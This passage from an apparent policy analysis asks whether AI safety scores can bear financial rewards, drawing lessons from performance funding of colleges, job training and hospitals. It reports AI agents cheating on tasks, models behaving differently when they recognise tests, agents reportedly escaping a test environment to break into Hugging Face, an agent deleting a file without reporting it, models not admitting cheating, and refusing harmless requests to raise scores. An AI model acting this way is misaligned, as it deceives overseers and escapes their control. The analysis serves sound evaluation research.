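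Real formulas are more complicated, and many states pay extra for disadvantaged graduates. But *The Financial Benefits and Burdens of Performance Funding* (Hagood, 2017) found that colleges with few resources were more likely to lose state money under PBF. The colleges that gained money were no more likely than others to increase the number of degrees they awarded. So PBF moved money towards better-resourced colleges without a matching improvement in results. The losses at historically Black four-year colleges under high-stakes formulas, mentioned earlier, fit this pattern.

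A state might accept such transfers if it wanted to send students and money to the colleges where students are most likely to graduate. The transfers are harder to defend if graduation rates differ mainly because colleges admit different students. They also pressure colleges that serve disadvantaged students to stop serving them.

Dividing a fixed sum also gave colleges a reason to keep good ideas to themselves. Fourteen people in the three-state study said PBF had reduced or could reduce cooperation between colleges, and 11 of them thought it already had. A faculty member in Tennessee recalled asking a state official, "Why would I ever share?" If the college found a better way to help its students graduate, larger colleges could copy it, gain more from it and take a bigger share of the same budget. Nobody has measured how much useful knowledge colleges withheld for this reason. A fixed fund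 for AI safety would give developers the same incentive to withhold research, and getting them to share it is one of the main things proponents of subsidies hope to achieve.

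## Whether AI safety scores can bear financial stakes

Colleges under performance-based funding could raise their performance figures without teaching better, because they decided which students to admit and which qualifications to award. AI developers control even more of what goes into a safety score. The lesson from colleges may or may not apply to AI, depending on how closely safety scores track a model's behaviour in use and how easily a developer can change them.

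### What safety scores miss

Yu and colleagues conclude from their review of 210 safety benchmarks that these tests are "an inadequate basis for asserting deployment safety". One reason is coverage. They classify 170 of the benchmarks (81%) as testing only for known problems, usually with prompts fixed in advance, and just two as looking for problems that nobody had anticipated. A developer paid on benchmarks of this kind would have no financial reason to look for new dangers. Also, 143 of the benchmarks (68%) use single exchanges, so they miss harm that builds up over a long conversation, much as the student loan default rate missed defaults after the third year. (Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as rough.)

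A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for this:

harmful requests answered, per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries of that kind

In one worked example, Claude 3 Haiku refuses 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful content. These categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying each category's share of queries by the share of requests not refused suggests that the model would answer about 11 harmful requests about self-harm and 69 for hateful content in every million queries. Raising either refusal rate by two points would improve a simple average by the same amount, but it would prevent 10 harmful answers per million queries for self-harm and 28 for hateful content. Self-harm could still be the higher priority, since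 one bad answer about it may do more damage than several hateful ones. A funder would have to decide in advance how its formula weighs frequency against severity.

The number of users matters as well. In a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good response in 12.5% of cases when the topic was a suicide attempt. But they estimated that the potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A reward for low failure rates would treat the two developers alike.

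For some common harms, researchers can at least estimate the financial losses that a score implies. Yu and colleagues do this for copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo on a medium-sized platform. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate in tests by the share of queries that try to provoke such failures (1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is roughly $14,000 a year, which they offer only as an order of magnitude. Only the failure rate comes from a safety benchmark. The other four numbers depend on who uses the model and what happens afterwards.

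### Scores that rise with general capability

Some safety scores improve whenever a developer builds a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, using a statistical method called principal component analysis. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score means a safer model in every row below.

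| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
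| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still be accurate, since more capable models may really be more truthful. But customers already pay developers to make their models more capable, so a government that rewarded high TruthfulQA scores would mostly be paying for improvements it would have got anyway. Britain's auditors found the same problem in employment schemes that paid for people who would have found jobs without help. When the correlation is strongly negative, as on the weapons benchmark, a reward for the raw score would go to developers of weak models, because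 the easiest way to score well is to build a model that knows very little.

The choice of formula can decide which of these a government pays for. One safety property is calibration, meaning that a model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time,

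Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Suppose model A says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while model B says it is 95% sure and is right 90% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. B is overconfident but scores 0.09, because its accuracy makes the second term small. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, whereas a measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 20.1%.

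The models in the study are far out of date, and later results suggest that some safety properties do not depend on capability alone. The research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed against attacks costing less than $300. The relationship between cheating and capability may also be unstable. According to Forkast, the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested, yet a later OpenAI model has the lowest rate in a new ranking discussed below. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. A legislature that revises its funding formula every few years would have trouble keeping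 up with those changes.

### Choosing the best of several versions

A developer can also report a better score without training on the test or making the model any safer. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each of which mishandles 5% of dangerous requests, and tests each on 200 such requests. On average a version fails on 10 of them, but luck will push some results up and others down. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1 failures, or 1.54 percentage points. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best version should score about

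5% − (1.54 × 1.54%) ≈ 2.6%

The bell curve is an approximation, and the exact calculation gives 2.8%. Either way, the developer can truthfully report a failure rate just over half the real one.

| Equally safe versions tested | Expected best result, 200 items | Expected best result, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 4.1% |

These figures assume that chance affects each version's score independently. Similar versions would tend to fail on the same items, so the gain in practice would often be smaller.

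A pass mark makes selecting among versions more valuable. If a certificate required a failure rate of 3% or less, a single version from the example would have a 12% chance of passing, but there would be a 73% chance that at least one of the ten passed.

One protection is to demand more certainty. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a score that would work as a licence to operate. For safety-critical uses, it would require the pessimistic end of the score's margin of error to meet the threshold. Under that rule, with 200 items and 95% confidence, a model could fail at most one item and still meet the 3% limit. The chance that at least one of the ten versions would pass falls to about 0.4%, but a much better model, with a true failure rate of 1%, would pass only 40% of the time. With 2,000 items, that better model would almost always pass, so a government that wants to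 attach money to a score should first pay for a long test.

#### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Some AI developers have already chosen which of their model versions' scores to publish on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they drew on records of about two million votes.

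The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to measure the role of luck. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company that published only the higher score would be benefiting from chance. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them, although some of that difference could be real.

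Private testing also gives developers material to train on. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a small model's training mixture from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test resembling the leaderboard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Chatbot Arena measures what users like rather than safety, but developers who did well on it gained only publicity and whatever business followed. Tying a tax credit or a government contract to a safety score would add to the temptation to game it.

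### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may notice that it is being evaluated and behave differently, a problem colleges did not have with their students when the state counted graduates. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the three main limitations that critics see in testing only a model's final version.

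Test recognition distorts a score only if it changes what the model does. Let a be a model's failure rate when it suspects a test, b its failure rate when it does not, and r the share of test cases in which it suspects one. Then

measured failure rate = r·a + (1 − r)·b

If a model fails equally often whether or not it suspects a test, test recognition makes no difference. But suppose, with invented numbers, that it fails 0.5% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 90% of test cases, its measured failure rate would be about 1%. If it suspected a test in only 5% of its real work, it would fail there 4.8% of the time, about five times as often.

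To estimate b, an evaluator needs cases in which the model does not suspect a test. In this example, about 50 of 500 test cases would qualify, and the model would probably fail only two or three of them. Those 50 cases may also be unusual in other ways, and a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

Financial rewards could make this worse even if every developer is honest. A developer that trains several versions and keeps the one with the lowest measured failure rate may be choosing the one best at spotting tests, because the score can't distinguish a fall in b from a rise in r.

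A model that recognises a test may still fail to game it. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's tests, a model tried to game the evaluation but was completely wrong about what it measured in about 70% of the samples. Recognition probably also matters less for refusal rates, because a dangerous request in a test looks much like one from a real user. Recognition is likely to distort scores most for deception and cheating, which the government has the fewest other ways to detect.

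Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

### The spread between developers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, suggests that leading models differ in how well they behave, so a reward may have room to improve their behavior. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that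 another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

The table draws on Gray Swan's own pages and on figures from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
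| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range in cheating rates, from 0.8% to 62.8%, is some of the best evidence for paying for a safety score. Luck is very unlikely to explain it, and FAR.AI found a similarly large gap in the strength of safeguards. The low rates show that a developer can build a model that rarely cheats on these tasks, whereas colleges facing graduation targets often lacked that kind of control over their results.

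The same spread makes it hard to decide whom to pay. If the government rewarded every model with a cheating rate below 5%, OpenAI and Anthropic would collect the money without changing anything, while a developer at 50.9% might consider the target out of reach. Hillman compares performance-based funding to merit scholarships, which mostly go to students who would have done well anyway. That comparison fits this case better than it fits many colleges. Paying for improvement would avoid this problem but create others. Google could claim a reduction of 55 percentage points by comparing Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, while OpenAI could hardly improve. A developer might even delay fixing a problem until the baseline year was over.

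Google's three results also show that "the developer's score" is ambiguous. Whoever designs a scheme would have to decide whether to base a company's reward on its best model's score, the average score of its models or the score of the model that most people use.

#### Other ways of counting

OpenAI did better than Anthropic in Gray Swan's ranking but worse in another test of cheating, run by AISI. AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and ran each model 475 times. OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI tested older models on different tasks, so both results may be right, but a reward based on one could go to a different company from a reward based on the other.

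The wording of the instructions also strongly affects how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the first set and 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter wording. Earlier audits found cheating in only 0.3% of one set of logs and 3.4% of successful runs in another. Those audits covered different models, but part of the difference is probably due to how thoroughly the auditors checked.

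Cheating is hard to measure largely because someone has to decide what counts as cheating, and both human reviewers and AI judges can get it wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent used one. This count is more reliable, but it covers only the loopholes the designers thought to plant.

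Even a reliable count may not apply outside the test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on groups of AI agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so a low cheating score for a single agent could mislead buyers.

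### How developers could choose easier cases

An AI developer has several counterparts to a college's cream-skimming, and each could improve its score without improving its safety techniques.

The simplest way to raise a safety score is to have the model refuse harmless requests that are hard to tell from dangerous ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 questions about toxic chemicals, of which 100 are dangerous. It refuses 90 of the dangerous questions and 50 of the harmless ones. The developer then makes it more cautious, and it refuses 99 dangerous questions and 1,050 harmless ones. The refusal rate for dangerous questions rises from 90% to 99%. Unlike the college in the earlier example, the developer has achieved something, because nine fewer people get a dangerous answer. But a thousand more people with harmless questions, such as nurses and chemistry teachers, now get no answer, and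 the score doesn't count them. Whether the trade is worthwhile may depend on the toxicity of the chemical, since refusing harmless questions is easier to justify for nerve agents than for drain cleaner.

A developer could also improve its incident figures by leaving difficult uses to its competitors. It might stop serving biology laboratories, or stop offering agents that work unsupervised for days. Its customers would probably go elsewhere, possibly to a company with weaker safeguards. Attackers can switch too, and FAR.AI's results suggest that they would lose little by using a weaker model. Withdrawing can be the responsible choice when the developer cannot make a use safe. But the score alone does not show whether a withdrawal was responsible, just as a college's graduation rate does not show what became of the applicants it rejected.

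Finally, a developer could submit a safer version of its model than the one it sells. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that a model on Chatbot Arena was the same as the one customers could buy. Kouremetis's results suggest that a developer could cut a model's cheating rate just by adding a few strict sentences to its instructions for the test, and then leave them out of the product.

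An honest developer can end up in much the same position by accident. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its model and the software around it. Tests of the released version also reveal little about earlier versions that the company uses internally. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

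### How AI developers differ from colleges

AI developers are in some ways easier to measure than colleges. Nobody can send the same student through college twice to see whether the first result was luck, but an evaluator can run the same model thousands of times at modest cost. The evaluator can also change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a request, and see how the result changes. The amount of noise in the best-of-ten example therefore depends largely on how many runs the evaluator can afford. Extra runs help less when a model can tell it is being tested, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the others too.

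Test items can also stay secret, whereas colleges always knew what the state would count. Gray Swan keeps its items private to keep them out of training data, and it publishes every result, which prevents developers from hiding bad ones. But Singh and colleagues point out that when a developer runs its own model for a leaderboard, it receives every question users ask the model. Secrecy therefore depends on where the test takes place and how often the evaluator writes new items.

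A government could also assign several experts to watch each AI developer, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. By comparison, one national study of performance-based funding covered 1,643 colleges. But nobody could evaluate the reward itself very well, because half a dozen companies are too few for the kind of comparison that researchers made between colleges.

The most important difference is that catastrophic harm from AI normally provides no outcome to count, whereas a state can eventually see whether its students graduated. As a rule of thumb, if no disaster has happened in n company-years, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly probability is below about 3/n. To confirm that the risk is below 0.2% a year, the government would need about 1,500 company-years without a disaster. With five developers, that would take 300 years, during which none of them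 could change its methods. So if a safety score were misleading about catastrophes, ordinary experience would be unlikely to reveal it in time.

Smaller failures are common enough to count. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving and classifies 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and their number depends on how many people use each model and choose to complain, so governments could not base payments on them as they stand. With better reporting, though, officials could check whether models with low cheating rates in tests also cause fewer everyday problems. If they do, a modest reward for a low rate would be defensible, provided the government chose which version of the model to test and kept the test items secret.

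It is less clear whether everyday failures predict catastrophic ones. According to InternetUA, a study Anthropic carried out in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. That is some reason to think that a low cheating rate matters for the larger risks. But to set the size of the reward, a government would need to know how much a fall in the cheating rate from 8% to 1% would reduce the chance of a disaster, and the study does not show that.

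## Which funding rules reduced cream-skimming and gaming

A government can change how much it pays for a result without changing how it measures the result. College funding usually does this through a premium, an extra payment for success with students who are less likely to graduate. Job training and hospital programmes have relied more on risk adjustment, which corrects a measured result for the difficulty of the cases. Both are meant to make hard cases as rewarding as easy ones. Other rules determine whether the government pays based on counts or rates, whether it pays the full amount at a single pass mark, and how many measures it divides the money among.

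### How large a premium needs to be

Suppose the college from the earlier example has one place left. A well-prepared entrant has a 70% chance of graduating and a less prepared one has a 30% chance. If the state pays $10,000 per graduate, the place earns $7,000 on average with the well-prepared entrant and $3,000 with the other. The college is indifferent only if

0.7 × payment for a well-prepared graduate = 0.3 × payment for a less prepared graduate

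so a less prepared graduate has to earn the college 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much, or about $23,300. This assumes that both students cost the same to teach. If the less prepared one needs an extra $1,000 of advising, the payment has to be ($7,000 + $1,000) / 0.3 ≈ $26,700, or 2.7 times as much.

Tennessee's premiums have been smaller. Under its 2010 formula, a university earned 40% more for an adult or low-income student. *Mitigating unintended impacts* (Gándara and Rutherford, 2018) reports that some campus officials thought this too little to make such students a priority. The state later raised the premium to 80% for a student in one target group and 100% for a student in two. Community colleges get 120% for a student in all three of their groups (Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury, 2017).

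| Payment relative to a normal graduate | Average earned per place by a student with a 30% chance | Chance of graduating at which the college is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no premium) | 0.30 | 70% |
| 1.4 (Tennessee, 2010) | 0.42 | 50% |
| 1.8 (one group) | 0.54 | 39% |
| 2.0 (two groups) | 0.60 | 35% |
| 2.2 (three groups) | 0.66 | 32% |
| 2.33 | 0.70 | 30% |

A well-prepared student earns 0.70 in every row. Tennessee's premiums may still be large enough for many students, since few of the groups that states target are 40 points less likely to graduate than everyone else. According to SCORE, an education advocacy group in Tennessee, the state also pays universities when students reach 30, 60 and 90 credits, and the premiums apply to those milestones too. Suppose half the money followed students who reach 30 credits, and 90% of well-prepared and 60% of less prepared students got that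 far. A well-prepared student would then earn the university 0.80 and a less prepared one 0.45, so paying 1.8 times the normal amount for the less prepared student would make up the difference.

Indiana has paid colleges a flat $6,000 for each low-income student who completed a bachelor's degree, according to Higher Ed Dive. If that was added to the normal payment, the total would reach the 2.3 ratio only where the normal payment was $4,500 or less.

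Even if the premium is the right size on average, colleges can still cream-skim within the target group. A low-income applicant with excellent grades might have a 70% chance of graduating. With an 80% premium, the college's expected payment for that applicant would be 1.26 times the standard payment for a graduate, more than for anyone else in the example. Colleges would compete for such applicants, and the state would pay extra for graduates who needed no extra help.

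### What premiums achieved

Two national studies from 2018 disagree about whom premiums helped. Gándara and Rutherford compared 187 universities that had a premium at some point between 1993 and 2014 with 64 that were under performance-based funding (PBF) without one. Where a state had premiums for both low-income and minority students, the share of students who had ever received a Pell Grant rose by 0.3 percentage points for each year the premiums lasted, relative to universities without premiums. The number of Hispanic students rose by 1.9% a year and the admission rate by about 0.8 points. But the number of Black students fell by 2.9% a year. (The article's text also mentions a 9.3-point gain in low-income enrolment from premiums of any kind, which its own estimates do not support. They imply about half a point after five years.)

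Robert Kelchen found nearly the reverse, that premiums raised the number of Black students and had no effect on other minority students or Pell recipients. Rosinger and colleagues, who include Kelchen, report the conflict without resolving it. The results may differ partly because researchers disagreed about which states had PBF in which years. Gándara and Rutherford also recorded only whether a premium existed, so a token bonus counted the same as a doubled payment. They suggest that universities may have met their targets by recruiting other groups that earned a premium, which could explain the fall in Black enrolment but not the rise Kelchen found.

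Premiums look less effective now that better data on the policies are available. *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* covers 581 universities from 1997 to 2019 and finds that premiums did not raise enrolment of the groups they targeted. At the most selective universities, there was some evidence that low-income enrolment fell even where the formula rewarded it. The comparison group was universities without PBF, so a premium that only cancelled out harm from PBF would appear to have no effect. The results hint at this for universities that serve mostly minority students, where minority enrolment fell under formulas without a premium for race. Across all universities, though, PBF without premiums did not clearly reduce enrolment either, so there was little harm for premiums to prevent.

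Results for graduates are somewhat better. In a 2021 brief, Ortagus and colleagues found that premiums for students aged 25 or over increased the number of associate degrees those students earned, while premiums for minority students had no effect on their degrees. In the brief, they found no effect on older students' bachelor's degrees, but in the version they published in 2023, they found an increase.

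Tennessee's 2010 formula gave community colleges the same 40% premium for adult and low-income students. According to Li's summary of *Raising the Stakes* (Li and Ortagus, 2019), which studied the formula's effects, the colleges then enrolled more low-income students but fewer students aged 25 or over, both in number and as a share of the total. Older students may have gone back to work as the economy recovered, in which case the 40% premium was too small to offset the change. The Conversation reports that racial gaps did not narrow in Ohio or Tennessee, although Ohio paid extra for minority graduates and Tennessee paid extra for groups that include many of them.

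Premiums worked best where colleges could respond by changing what they offered. Li reports that universities with a premium for science and engineering degrees awarded 11% to 12% more of them than universities under performance-based funding without one, even when only about 5% of funding depended on results. A university can add engineering places without having to help students make up for weak schooling. Many states were also promoting these subjects in other ways at the time, so the premium may not explain the whole difference.

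### Risk adjustment and the job training programme

Premiums pay providers more for each hard case, while risk adjustment lowers the standard for providers with many hard cases. Under risk adjustment, a funder predicts the result that a typical provider would get with the same people, then pays for the difference between the actual and predicted results. The college described earlier would gain nothing under this rule by turning away 200 less prepared applicants.

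The longest American experience with this comes from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a 1982 law that paid for training for poor adults and young people until 2000. About 600 local agencies ran the programme. The government held back about 6% of the main grant, mainly for bonuses to agencies that met performance standards. The early standards covered the share of trainees who had a job when they left, their average wage, and the cost of each placement. Later ones covered employment and earnings 13 weeks after leaving. The Department of Labor supplied a statistical model that states could use to adjust each agency's standards:

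agency's standard = national standard + Σ weight × (agency's share of a group − national share)

Suppose the national standard is that 62% of trainees find jobs, and the weight for long-term welfare recipients is −0.2. If 30% of an agency's trainees are long-term recipients, compared with 20% nationally, its standard would be 62 − 0.2 × 10 = 60%. The model also adjusted for local conditions such as unemployment.

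#### Timing the exits

The adjustment did not fix a weakness in how the programme counted results. An agency decided when a trainee had formally left, and could keep someone enrolled for up to 90 days after training ended. In a series of papers, the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke showed that agencies used this freedom to win bonuses. Agencies tended to record trainees with jobs as leaving promptly, and to keep jobless trainees enrolled in case they found work within the 90 days.

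Agencies also chose which year to record their failures in. Suppose an agency has to place 60% of its leavers in jobs by the end of June. It has recorded 100 leavers, 62 of them with jobs, and has 20 more trainees who have finished training but have no job. It can record three of them now and still pass, with 62 out of 103, but a fourth would bring it below 60%. If only 50 of the 100 had jobs, the agency would fail anyway, so it might as well record all 20 in June and keep them out of next year's results. Courty and Marschke found year-end patterns of this kind and concluded that the manipulation made the training less effective. They later found that a measure's link to trainees' real earnings gains weakened once the government began paying agencies based on it, which is close to a direct test of Goodhart's law.

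#### Who got in, and what the standards measured

Staff did less cream-skimming than the bonuses might suggest. James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber found that staff at one agency in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured applicants with poor job prospects, despite the effect on the agency's results. Other studies found some selection of more employable people. Part of the difference between participants and other eligible people arose before staff chose anyone, because many eligible people never heard of the programme or did not apply. Risk adjustment may have reduced cream-skimming, but so may the staff's wish to help those worst off, and nobody ran the programme without risk adjustment to compare the results.

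The more serious problem was that the standards measured the wrong outcomes. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 agencies to receive JTPA services or be turned away, so they could estimate how much training raised earnings. In a 2002 article, Heckman, Smith and Carolyn Heinrich used data from this experiment and found that the short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to long-run gains in employment and earnings. They also found that cream-skimming had reduced efficiency only slightly, because easy cases gained about as much from training as hard ones.

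A placement measure can mislead if, for example, one trainee would earn $15,000 a year without training and $16,000 with it, while another would earn $4,000 without it and $8,000 with it. A standard based on wages favours the first trainee, who gained $1,000, over the second, who gained $4,000. Risk adjustment corrects for this only as far as its model can predict what each person would have earned without training. It can't correct for the delay when a long course keeps someone out of work now but leads to a better job in three years.

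### Hospital penalties

Since October 2012, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The maximum cut is now 3%. Medicare adjusts each hospital's expected number of returns for age and illness, but until October 2018 it took no account of poverty, so hospitals in poor districts lost more in penalties. It now sorts hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and compares each hospital with the median of its group. A hospital with 4% more returns than expected can avoid a penalty if the median hospital in its group has 5% more than expected.

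Karen Joynt Maddox and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the new rule cut total penalties by about $22 million for the fifth of hospitals with the most low-income patients and raised them by about $12 million for the fifth with the fewest. This is a modest shift in a programme whose penalties exceed $500 million a year. The rule moved money as intended and gave hospitals less reason to avoid poor patients, but the calculation does not show whether they changed whom they treat. The drawback is that a hospital can now escape a penalty by being average among hospitals that all do badly.

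Risk adjustment also depends on records that the recipient writes. Shortly before the penalties began, a new claims format let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. Patients then looked sicker on paper, which lowered risk-adjusted readmission rates. Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this change accounted for about half of the decline that others had credited to the penalties. The hospitals may have done nothing wrong, but a hospital that wanted to look better could record more illnesses.

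Poor risk adjustment can itself cause harm. From 2013 to 2016, a trial Medicare scheme paid doctors more for better quality and lower spending. According to Medical Xpress' *Pay-for-performance fails to perform* (2017), it took money from doctors with sicker, poorer patients to pay bonuses to practices with richer, healthier ones. Cattel and Eijkenaar (2019) reviewed 18 newer health payment schemes, which commonly included risk adjustment. In the schemes that researchers had evaluated, spending generally grew more slowly, with equal or better quality. Since the schemes combined many features, we can't tell from their results how much risk adjustment contributed.

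### Counts or rates

Paying colleges per graduate instead of for their graduation rate removes only part of the motive for cream-skimming. Colleges no longer gain by turning applicants away and leaving their places empty, but a full college can still gain by replacing a less prepared student with a better prepared one. Paying per graduate can also favour large colleges and quick certificates. Tennessee pays mainly for counts, but also for two measures that adjust for size: the six-year graduation rate and degrees per 100 full-time students.

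No study has compared formulas that reward counts with otherwise similar ones that reward rates. *Will the Tide Lift All Boats* (Favero and Rutherford, 2019) provides the nearest evidence, covering both kinds of outcome under PBF in general. When PBF put universities' basic funding at risk, its effect on the number of degrees differed little between more and less selective universities. For graduation and retention rates, the benefits went mainly to universities that were already well placed, and historically Black universities were more likely to see graduation rates fall. This is a reason to be careful about rewarding rates, though the pattern might have been the same whatever outcomes the formulas rewarded.

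### Pass marks or sliding payments

The job training agencies gained from moving year-end failures from June to July only because of a pass mark. They would have gained nothing if each placement had earned the same sum. Pass marks for individuals cause a related problem, since public agencies have sometimes concentrated on people just below the mark and neglected those far below it.

Suppose a government offers $10 million to an AI developer whose model fails at most 3% of safety tests. A developer at 3.1% gains the full $10 million by improving a tenth of a point, while one that goes from 8% to 4% gets nothing. If the government instead pays $2 million for each point below 8%, the tenth of a point earns $200,000 and the larger improvement earns $8 million. Developers then have less reason to test ten versions and submit the one with the luckiest score, although each point gained by luck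 still earns $2 million. A sliding scale also pays developers whose models fall short of any sensible minimum, so a government may want to keep a pass mark for permission to sell and use the sliding scale for the reward.

Averaging over several years also discourages changes in timing. Tennessee's formula uses three-year rolling averages, according to Research for Action (2021). If a college brings 30 graduations forward by a year, it gets the same total, only sooner. However, averaging also slows the reward, because a real improvement takes three years to count in full.

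### One measure or several

In theory, funders should use several measures when a single one would lead people to neglect other work, but each extra measure leaves less money riding on the others. Gándara and Rutherford note that Arizona gave three measures equal weight, while South Carolina's abandoned policy had more than 30. In the earlier example, a college with $54 million in state funding had $3.8 million at stake. With three equal measures, doing 10% better on one of them would be worth about $126,000. With 30, it would be worth $12,600, barely enough to pay for a part-time adviser.

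Li recommends using a few measures, including progress towards a degree, and choosing different measures for research universities and community colleges. The advice is sensible, but it rests more on experience and the opinions of funding experts than on comparisons. Adding a measure can also create a new distortion. The Department of Labor dropped its standard for cost per placement because the standard encouraged agencies to offer short, cheap training.

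### The strength of the evidence

The order below reflects how directly researchers have observed each rule working. Even the evidence at the top is modest.

| Rule | Evidence that it reduced the problem | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk adjustment and comparison with similar recipients | Measured fall in penalties for hospitals with many poor patients; effect on whom they treat unknown | Can excuse poor work, and depends on the recipient's records |
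| Premiums | Several national studies; clearest for science degrees and older graduates, conflicting or absent for enrolment | Extra money for some cases that were never hard |
| Sliding payments and rolling averages | Strong evidence that recipients game pass marks; no direct test of the alternatives | Payment for weak results, or delayed payment for good ones |
| Counts instead of rates | Simple arithmetic and indirect evidence | Rewards size and cheap output |
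| Several measures | Mainly theory and expert opinion | Dilutes each reward |

The longer measurement window for student loan defaults had mixed results, since it caught more defaults but also encouraged longer postponements. How well any of these rules works also depends on the share of funding at stake and how long the programme lasts, because a premium on a trivial or short-lived payment adds little.

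### Equivalents for AI

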